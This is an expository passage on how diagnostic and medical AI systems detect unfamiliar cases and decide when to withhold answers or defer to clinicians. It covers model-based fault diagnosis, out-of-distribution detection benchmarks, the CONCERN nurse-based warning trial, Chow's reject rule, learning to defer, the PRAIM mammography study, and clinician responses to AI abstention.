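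In a hypothetical cooling circuit, a pump sends water through a chiller and then through a hospital scanner. From the pump's speed and the scanner's workload, the model predicts a flow of 20 litres a minute, a pressure of 3.0 bar at the pump and a temperature of 25°C where the water leaves the scanner. The sensors read 24 litres a minute, 2.3 bar and 30°C, and each differs from the prediction by much more than normal measurement error.

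| | Flow | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | Low | High | High |
| Leak before the scanner | Low | Low | High |
| Chiller failure | Normal | Normal | High |
| Observed pattern | High | Low | High |

The observed pattern fits none of the three signatures. The leak comes closest, with two matches out of three, so a program that had to choose would send a technician to look for a leak. But none of the listed faults raises the flow, so a combination of them is unlikely to explain the pattern either. The system should report "cooling fault present, cause not identified" and list the three deviations.

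Those deviations help an engineer who knows the circuit. Higher flow at a lower pressure suggests that the water is taking a path with less resistance, perhaps around the chiller through a bypass valve that has stuck open.

A program that only searched for the listed signatures might report nothing when an unlisted fault occurred, so the check for deviations has to come first and be able to raise an alert by itself. A match doesn't prove the cause either, because a kinked hose could produce the same three deviations as a blocked filter, and the program would report a blocked filter.

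### The unknown mode

Early diagnostic programs relied on lists of faults and could go wrong when a fault was missing from the list. Later ones used only a description of correct behaviour, which let them detect unforeseen faults but made them poor at judging which explanation was likely. Such a program would rate a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit permanently, even when disconnected.

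de Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, combined the two approaches in a program called Sherlock. Each component has a list of possible modes, such as working, stuck open or clogged, and each mode has a prior probability. Every component also has an unknown mode, which makes no predictions and so can never conflict with the evidence.

Their example is a chain of three inverters, circuit elements that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With an input of 0, the chain should output 1, but it outputs 0. The first two inverters usually fail by sticking at 1 and the third by sticking at 0, and each of these faults has a prior probability of 0.8 percent. Every other faulty mode, including the unknown one, has a prior of 0.1 percent.

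Sherlock first removes every explanation that the measurement contradicts. A mode that predicted the measurement keeps its full weight. The unknown mode predicts neither 0 nor 1, so its weight falls by half. A second test, with an input of 1, gives the correct output, 0. All the remaining named faults also predict 0, so only the unknown modes lose weight again.

| Explanation | Weight after two tests | Probability |
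|---|---:|---:|
| Third inverter stuck at 0 | 0.8 | 45.0% |
| Second inverter stuck at 1 | 0.8 | 45.0% |
| First inverter stuck at 0 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| Unknown fault, for each inverter | 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025 | 1.4% |

The best next step is to repeat the first test and measure between the second and third inverters. Suppose that point and the final output both read 0. The third inverter should have turned the 0 into a 1, so it must be faulty, and the probability that it is stuck at 0 rises to about 97 percent. If another repeat then gives an output of 1, the inverter cannot be stuck at 0, and only its unknown mode remains. The program has detected and located a fault that it cannot name, perhaps a loose connection that fails only some of the time. According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs in this position either proposed useless measurements or gave up.

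The weak point is the prior probability of the unknown mode, since failure records contain little information about unforeseen faults. If the prior is too high, the program will report ordinary faults as unidentified, and if it is too low, the program will keep naming the wrong fault until the evidence rules out every fault on its list. Peter Struss, who also worked on model-based diagnosis, argued against using either probabilities or an unknown mode, and preferred to introduce fault descriptions only when the reasoning required them.

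### Measuring distance from familiar cases

Medical systems usually have to learn what is normal from examples, because nobody can write down what a whole patient should do or how every normal X-ray should look, as an engineer can for an inverter's behaviour. Open-set recognition assigns cases to known classes and rejects those that belong to none. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and aims to detect any input unlike the data developers used to train and test the system. Such an input could show a new disease or a familiar one photographed with a new camera.

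Many methods measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it assigns a label. The training cases of each class form a cluster in the space of possible features. The Mahalanobis method, one of the most common, gives a case with features f the score

D(f) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

where μ_c is the centre of the cluster for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest cluster, measured relative to the normal spread.

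When the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results. Suppose feature A has a standard deviation of 1 and feature B has a standard deviation of 3. A case that differs from the centre by 4 on feature A alone scores 4²/1² = 16, while one that differs by 6 on feature B alone scores 6²/3² = 4. The second case is further from the centre in ordinary distance but less unusual, because feature B varies more.

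The system also needs a cut-off beyond which it rejects a case. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) describes a method that fits a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances among correctly classified training cases. The method then uses this curve to convert a new case's distance into a probability that the case belongs to no known class.

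They also found that one fault can form several clusters. In data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare methods, the same fault produced separate clusters when the plant ran in different operating modes. A single centre would fall between the clusters, and a boundary wide enough to include them all would also include empty space where data from an unknown fault could fall. Their method gives each cluster its own centre, and they report that it identified unknown faults better than existing methods on two simulated datasets and one from a real industrial process.

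*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses two simpler rules for faults in machine bearings. It labels a case unknown if its distance to the nearest class is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest, or if it lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest class. The first rule would label a case at distances of 4 and 10 unknown, but not one at 2 and 10. In the tests, the known conditions were a normal bearing, an inner-ring fault and an outer-ring fault, and the unknowns were combinations of faults. Rules that detect such combinations may not detect an unrelated problem, such as contaminated lubricant.

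### Results on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detection methods on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of three of the methods on the tissue slides. The middle column mostly combines a new tumour type or species with a new scanner or laboratory.

| Method | New scanner only | New tumour type or species | Different kind of specimen |
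|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis, many network layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The version that used many layers was the best method overall, but it was better at detecting a new scanner than a new type of tumour. Its performance fell sharply on one set of slides that contained a new tumour type but came from the same scanner and institution as the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its strong results depended heavily on changes in how the images were made. Its developers' procedure also sets the weight of each layer using examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital could not count on having.

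Low confidence was a poor sign that an image was unfamiliar. The highest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.53 (chance would give 0.5) across the new conditions in all three kinds of image. On the pig surgery footage, methods based on the classifier's outputs averaged 0.34, worse than chance, because the classifier tended to label unfamiliar images more confidently than familiar ones.

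Detection methods can miss even conspicuous oddities. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of manufactured parts. In a classifier for skin lesions, which are reddish, the Mahalanobis method had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for images marked with red ink than for those marked with black ink. To rule out differences other than colour, the researchers also recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

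Their explanation is that the colour differences lay mostly along directions in which the training features already varied widely. Because the method divides by variance, it discounts those directions, just as it discounted feature B. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour reduced the effect for several methods. But ink is only one kind of oddity, and a developer would need to know which directions to remove before another kind appeared.

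Better classifiers are only a partial remedy. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a study of brain-activity recordings, reports that simple scoring rules remain competitive and that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. However, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that more powerful networks can worsen one kind of error, in which the classifier confidently accepts an unknown that closely resembles a known class. They did not test medical images, but a rare disease that looks like a common one would present the same problem.

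Detection works best when the input is clearly the wrong type. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray fed to a system meant for retinal photographs. Filtering out such images is worthwhile, but it is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar disease in a good retinal photograph.

### The case against general novelty detectors

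Li, Lu and colleagues argue that using distance or confidence scores to detect cases from outside the training population is misconceived, because neither score measures that. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. A distance score can therefore miss a new kind of object that has ordinary features, and a confidence score can flag an ordinary image because it is ambiguous.

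To find the limit of any method based on a network's features, researchers trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage, which real detectors lack, it could not completely separate the two groups using the largest network tested. Across 14 networks, methods based on classifier outputs accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average when cut-offs were set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

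Adding an "other" label and training it on varied examples may catch only new cases that resemble the ones developers thought to include. Li, Lu and colleagues tried such a label in a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

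Unusual inputs are often harmless, and it may be better for a system to handle images from another hospital correctly than to flag them. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy by more than 10 percent on images that had changed in appearance but still showed known objects.

False alarms can also far outnumber useful warnings. Suppose that, of 1,000 scans, 10 show a new disease and another 100 come from a new scanner that causes no errors. A detector that flags 60 percent of the disease scans, 90 percent of the new-scanner scans and 5 percent of the rest will raise about 140 flags, only 6 of them for the new disease.

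The argument is convincing against any claim that one detector can recognise every possible novelty, but less so against detectors with a narrow purpose. Gutbrod and colleagues think that detecting a new scanner can matter more in medicine than trying to make the model work on every scanner, because medical training data are often scarce. A hospital can find out whether a new scanner is harmless by checking the model's accuracy on a sample of its images, and can then switch off the detector's flag for that scanner.

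The argument also does not apply in the same way to the cooling circuit, where detection relies on a model of how the water should behave rather than on features learned for telling faults apart. That check still misses any fault that leaves all three measurements within their normal range. A partial detector is useful as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof that the input is familiar. Tests with faults held out of training can show which kinds it misses.

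A system that monitors patients can also check whether someone is getting worse, regardless of how unusual the case is. Harmless oddities then matter less, and the system does not need to identify the disease.

### Warning without a diagnosis

The Epic Deterioration Index and the CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) Early Warning System are two scores of this kind. Most such scores rely heavily on vital signs and laboratory results, but CONCERN analyses how nurses record their work. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that this is because nurses who are worried about a patient change how they measure that patient.

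A nurse might notice unusual pallor, or blood pressure that recovers slowly after staff turn the patient in bed. Sarah Rossetti, who leads the project, gives these examples in KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes*. The nurse may then take measurements more often or at unusual times. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model converts the frequency and timing of these assessments into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

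Other staff may otherwise not learn of the nurse's concern. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that they rarely read nurses' comments in the record, although there is evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before vital signs change. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* adds that nurses can find it hard to justify a concern when the vital signs have not changed or another model has not yet reached its threshold.

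Nurses' worry can be measured directly. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses at the Mayo Clinic to rate each patient's potential for deterioration on a five-point scale. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, these ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. CONCERN infers something similar from existing records, so nurses have no extra form to fill in.

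*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a randomised trial, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The researchers randomised clinical units instead of individual patients because everyone working on a unit would see the scores. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with CONCERN. It ran for a year at each site.

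Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives these results for the units with the system, compared with usual care:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---:|
| Risk of death | −35.6% |
| Length of stay | −11.2% |
| Risk of sepsis | −7.5% |
| Unanticipated transfers to intensive care | +24.9% |

The 35.6 percent figure for deaths is a relative change in the risk of dying at any given moment among patients still in hospital. It does not mean that 35.6 percent of patients, or 35.6 percent of those who would otherwise have died, were saved. Deaths and length of stay were the main planned outcomes. Columbia does not list sepsis among the planned outcomes, so the sepsis result deserves less weight.

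The fall in deaths suggests that transfers to intensive care rose because staff were moving patients sooner, not because more patients were becoming critically ill. A later analysis of 1,013 encounters with unanticipated transfers found that patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die than those from other units. This is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because if the system led staff to transfer patients who were less ill, the death rate among transferred patients would have fallen even if the transfers had helped nobody.

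Another analysis covered 54 patients who developed sepsis and whose score had changed before a transfer. Those who reached intensive care sooner were more likely to survive, and all patients died if they were transferred more than 36 hours after the score rose. With so few patients, the 36-hour mark may be due to chance. Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

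Randomisation makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison of the Epic Deterioration Index. But the trial tested the score together with the staff's response to it, so the effect might differ in a hospital whose staff respond differently. A later study, whose authors included two of CONCERN's leaders, applied the modelling approach elsewhere, to records from 208 American hospitals, and found that charting patterns could again predict deterioration.

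CU Anschutz also reports that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than typical methods, though this is the most favourable result and the typical gain may be smaller. The early detection depends on a nurse having noticed something. In a short-staffed unit, a record with few entries may mean that nobody had time to look, and a hospital that automated the recording of vital signs could unintentionally remove part of the signal.

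### A changed patient or a broken sensor

Any system that warns about unexplained changes will also warn about changes caused by its own equipment. Williams, Quinn and McIntosh, in *Factorial Switching Kalman Filters for Condition Monitoring in Neonatal Intensive Care*, explain that a premature baby's readings depend on the baby's health, what staff are doing to the baby and how the monitoring equipment is working. A falling temperature could mean that the baby is getting cold, that a nurse has opened the incubator or that the probe has come off the skin.

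The speed of the change is one clue. A body cannot cool from 37°C to 30°C in a minute, so a reading that falls that fast may come from a loose probe cooling to air temperature.

A second clue is whether related measurements have changed too. In the cooling circuit, a broken flow sensor would have given one wrong reading while the pressure and temperature still matched their predictions. All three deviated, so no single broken sensor can explain the pattern. This reasoning fails when sensors share a cable or a power supply, because one electrical fault can disturb several readings. It can also miss a real problem, since an illness may change only one measurement in its early stages.

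Comparing two independent measurements of the same thing is often more informative, but it requires some knowledge of the body. If the heart monitor shows a flat line while the oxygen sensor on the finger detects a steady pulse, an electrode has probably come loose. If the heart monitor shows a regular rhythm but the finger sensor detects no pulse, the sensor may have slipped, or the heart may have electrical activity without pumping blood, which is a cardiac arrest. A program that treated every disagreement between sensors as an equipment fault would suppress the alarm for that arrest.

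Records of what staff are doing can settle many of the remaining cases. Taking blood or opening an incubator disturbs the readings in patterns that a system can learn to recognise, as it does the signs of a slow heartbeat. A later version of the neonatal model added a state for changes that matched no known pattern, similar to the unknown mode in Sherlock. If the system still cannot distinguish a sick patient from a faulty sensor, its message should give both possibilities and tell staff to check the patient first, because a loose probe is less urgent.

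## When a system should withhold its answer

Every check by a nurse, doctor or engineer takes time, so a system needs a rule for which cases to answer itself and which to leave to a person. A system that abstains, or withholds its answer, should tell the user so. A system that defers also sends the case to a named person or a second system for a decision.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule dates from a 1970 paper by C. Chow: give an answer only if the expected cost of being wrong is lower than the cost of referring the case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write it in a form that works for any set of costs. For a case x, the lowest expected cost of any answer is

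r(x) = min_a Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(y, a)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the truth is y, and ℓ(y, a) is the cost of answering a when the truth is y. The system answers if r(x) is below the referral cost and abstains if it is above.

Suppose the only answers are yes and no, either kind of error carries a penalty of 1, and a referral carries a penalty of c. The system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and refer the cases in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the limits are 20 and 80 percent. The system only has to determine which side of a limit the case is on, because 88 percent and 96 percent both lead to yes.

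Referring a case can also be worse than guessing. The likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for a referral is more than half the penalty for a wrong answer, guessing always has the lower expected penalty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, makes the same point about referral penalties in general.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

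In medicine, missing a sick patient and raising a false alarm are rarely equally serious. Suppose that the first carries a loss of 50, the second a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.3, and that the patient has the disease with probability p. Clearing the patient has an expected loss of 50p, and a warning has an expected loss of 1 − p.

Clearing a patient has a lower expected loss than referral when 50p < 0.3, which means p < 0.006. A warning has a lower expected loss than referral when 1 − p < 0.3, which means p > 0.7. The system therefore clears patients when p is below 0.6 percent, issues a warning when it is above 70 percent, and refers everyone in between.

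| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of warning | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.4% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Clear |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 8% | 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 45% | 22.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 80% | 40.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Warn |

The system needs 99.4 percent confidence to clear a patient but only 70 percent to issue a warning, so a single cut-off would not work. Under these cut-offs, the patient with an 8 percent risk in the earlier entropy example would see a doctor instead of getting a "no".

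If nobody could take referrals, the system should warn about every patient whose risk is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. At that threshold, a warning and a clearance each have an expected loss of 0.98, so a referral with a loss above 0.98 is never worthwhile.

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. The decision to clear a patient depends on the model's accuracy at very low risks, so good calibration on average is not enough.

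That accuracy is also hard to check. If the true risk of illness among 1,000 cleared patients were 0.6 percent, a hospital would usually find between 2 and 11 who were ill. If it were 1 percent, the hospital would usually find between 4 and 17, so a count of 8 would be consistent with either risk.

The hospital can instead skip the probabilities and choose the two limits directly, by trying different pairs on past cases and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. The model then only has to rank patients correctly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that this approach has done better than Chow's rule on real data. However, the hospital still needs enough past cases of the disease to find the lower limit.

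### Coverage and selective risk

Hospitals may find it hard to say how bad a referral is compared with a missed cancer. Franc and colleagues describe two methods that don't require this comparison. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss from errors across those cases. A hospital can set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible.

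To see the trade-off, a developer sorts past cases by the model's confidence and counts the errors at each level of coverage. Here is an invented model tested on 1,000 cases, with every error counted as 1:

| Coverage | Cases answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |

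Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. A hospital with staff to review 200 of the 1,000 cases would choose 80 percent coverage and accept that 4 percent of the automatic answers are wrong. A hospital that could tolerate only a 2 percent error rate would have to review 400 cases. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system answers every case whose expected loss from error is below a cut-off.

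The curve falls steeply at first because 48 of the 80 errors are among the 200 least confident cases. It would be flat if the system abstained at random. It rises again at the end because four of the 200 most confident answers are wrong. Those four patients might have a disease missing from the model's list, and a stricter confidence cut-off would not remove such errors.

The curve also depends on how the developer weights errors. If 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a system that clears everyone has a selective risk of 0.6 percent at full coverage. If each miss is given a weight of 50, the average loss is 0.3 per woman, the same as for referring them all in the earlier example.

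### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, although the person who receives the case can also be wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example the doctor misses one in ten of the sick patients. A referral then costs 0.3 + 50 × 0.1 × p, or 0.3 + 5p. The risk below which the system should clear a patient rises only from 0.6 to 0.67 percent, but the risk above which it should give a warning falls from 70 to about 12 percent. At a 30 percent risk, a referral now costs 1.8 and a warning 0.7.

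Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for the expert's mistakes by training on past cases that include them. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions together: a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. The training data include both the true answer and the expert's answer.

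If all errors are equally harmful and consulting the expert has no drawbacks, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should answer if experts are right only half the time on such cases. A model with a 90 percent chance should defer if experts almost never get such cases wrong, perhaps because a doctor at the bedside can see something missing from the record.

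A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier can only separate patients with a straight line. Their example has two groups of patients, and experts are always right about the larger one, whose pattern is too complicated for a line. A classifier trained on everyone fits neither group well. If it is trained together with the model that decides when to defer to experts, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to them.

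The main practical difficulty is that the system learns from particular experts, so a model of how senior radiologists err may poorly predict the errors of the trainee on duty at night. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choose both which expert gets a case and what information that expert receives, accounting for the cost of each.

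*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) points out that learning to defer divides the authority to decide between the model and the human, so nobody consults the human on cases the model keeps. In decision support, the system only chooses whether to show its prediction. The paper also describes a 2023 method that estimates whether the person is more likely to be right than the AI. If so, the system either hides its recommendation or shows it only after the person has made a judgement.

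### The PRAIM mammography study

AI software made by the company Vara and used in German breast screening combines several of these ideas. In the screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a conference of radiologists discusses any case that either of them finds suspicious. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and at least one of the two did so for 260,739 women.

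The software scores each examination and applies two cut-offs. It tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist then reads the examination as unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The software gives no prediction for the rest, about 39 percent of examinations in the AI group.

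| AI group | Examinations | What followed |
|---|---:|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 154,891 | Radiologists still found 20 cancers |
| No prediction | about 101,900 | Radiologists read them without AI advice |
| Suspicious enough for the safety net | 3,959 | Alert shown in 2,233 and accepted in 1,077, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses |

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They called back about the same number of women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

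The study was not randomised, so its results depend a good deal on how it adjusted for differences between the groups. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged "normal" and switched to their ordinary software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists read sometimes with the AI software and sometimes without it. Part of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous, so the benefit to patients was still uncertain.

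Radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM, so the study does not show that the software can clear women without them. In a simulation where radiologists skipped the examinations tagged "normal", their reading fell by 56.7 percent and detection was still 16.7 percent higher than without AI. But the study could count only the cancers that somebody found. Counting those that the software and both radiologists missed takes two to three years of follow-up.

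Thresholds that suit one programme may also need changing in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites without influencing care, the new data differed enough from earlier data that the system needed new thresholds.

### Whether people decide as if there were no AI

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by simulation. They take the model's predictions for a set of cases and, where the model would have abstained, substitute the decisions people made on those cases without AI. This assumes that people who know the system has abstained decide just as they would if it did not exist.

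In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathing trouble. For each case, they chose treatments and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. A patient can have any combination of these three conditions.

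The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw a score from a real model for every condition. The rest saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced those likely to mislead them. The researchers chose these in advance, picking 28 of the model's 135 predictions on which its average accuracy was only 10 percent. The results for those 28 were:

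| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the AI's incorrect predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy. But the clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, though they also diagnosed fewer that patients didn't have. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, a relative increase of 18 percent that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by a relative 35 percent, which was significant.

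Overall accuracy does not show this change because it counts both kinds of error equally. If a missed diagnosis is 50 times as harmful as a false one, seven more missed diagnoses per 100 patients with a condition outweigh six fewer false ones per 100 patients without it, unless the condition is very rare. If the increase in missed diagnoses is real, abstention could leave these patients worse off than having no AI.

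Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations, one of which is that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the condition was absent. The study tried to prevent this with a compulsory question at the start, which clinicians could pass only by answering that the model might or might not predict that the patient had the condition. They could still have made the mistake later, when the message appeared beside scores for two other conditions.

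Another explanation is that those neighbouring scores cause availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees high scores for pneumonia and COPD may think less about heart failure, which has no score.

The remaining explanation is that a deferral makes a case seem harder and pushes clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated cases as harder when the model deferred, but the average rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale, which seems a small change to explain a 35 percent rise in missed treatments. The study was not designed to separate the three explanations.

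The study also tested abstention in an unusually favorable setting. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong and hid almost no good ones, whereas a real system has to estimate this from its own uncertainty and will hide some correct predictions. For the conditions that the model mostly got right, seeing its scores raised diagnostic accuracy from 80 percent to about 85 percent, so hiding those scores would have lost that gain.

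The setting was also artificial because clinicians answered an online survey of about 20 minutes, with no patient in front of them and little practice with the tool. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison between those cases and the ones with AI. The results are good evidence that simulations can mislead, but weaker evidence of how many diagnoses clinicians would miss on a ward.

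### The mix of referred cases

People's accuracy can also depend on which cases a system sends them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deferring cases to a person on chest X-rays. About 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10 percent of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 percent of those with a collapsed lung. Sending more of the rare, dangerous cases to a person is often desirable, but the person then sees a different mix of cases than usual.

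The researchers asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, to find out whether the mix of the two types matters. Participants who saw mostly one type, whether smooth or not, were less accurate on that type than participants who saw a more even mix. The researchers think that people expected a balance and began to doubt their judgement after a long run of the same answer. This was an exploratory finding in people without special training, and radiologists, who are used to long runs of normal scans, may react differently. Telling reviewers what mix to expect would be an easy precaution.

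### How abstention affects later advice

Abstention can also change how people respond when the system next gives advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds.

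One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI abstained on two randomly chosen decisions and displayed "No advice available." The researchers told this group that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged that its input would help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

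| Acceptance of later advice | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else was not significant on its own in the main analysis. People's reaction to abstention was related to how skilled they believed they were, but their actual accuracy did not predict it.

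Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Acceptance fell from 57 percent early in the experiment to 41 percent later among those who always received advice, but rose from 61 to 67 percent among those who experienced abstentions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, because confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. The self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

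If the result held in hospitals, abstention might keep experienced doctors willing to consider advice while making less confident staff slightly less willing. That is uncertain, because the participants were not professionals, the experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the AI's advice was always sound. The AI also abstained at random, so its abstentions did not indicate how difficult a decision was. A hospital testing such a system should at least report results separately for junior and senior staff, because opposite effects could cancel out in an overall average.

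### Wording an abstention

When a system withholds its answer, its message would be clearer if it named the condition and said that it is still possible, for example: "Heart failure not ruled out. The model could not give a reliable estimate because the X-ray is blurred." The messages "the model defers to you" and "No advice available" don't tell the user whether the condition is still possible.

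The words "not ruled out" matter because an abstention can mean that the risk is higher than average. Under the cost rule, the system clears the patients with the lowest risks, so those it refers are more likely to be ill. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 16 of every 1,000 examinations without a "normal" tag (including those that could trigger the safety net) and in about 0.13 of every 1,000 with one. A clinician who took a missing tag as reassurance would be misreading a sign of higher risk. A hospital that knows how often its own referred patients have the condition could include that figure in the message.

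The message should also include the reason the system withheld its answer, so that staff know how to respond. A blurred image needs to be retaken, and an ambiguous case needs a different response from one that is unfamiliar to the model.

The screen could reduce availability bias by listing withheld conditions in the same place and type size as scored ones, and by requiring a judgement on each. When the system abstains, the screen should not show the withheld prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for animals in wildlife photographs and saw the model's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. Pesenti and colleagues report that seeing the prediction shifted people's answers towards it.

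These suggestions are based on the likely causes of the errors. Neither Jabbour nor Wolczynski compared different wordings. Jabbour and colleagues recommend more training in what a deferral means. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend explaining why the system sometimes abstains, but their participants had already read a carefully tested explanation, and the less confident ones still accepted somewhat less advice afterwards.

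## Whether language models admit that they do not know

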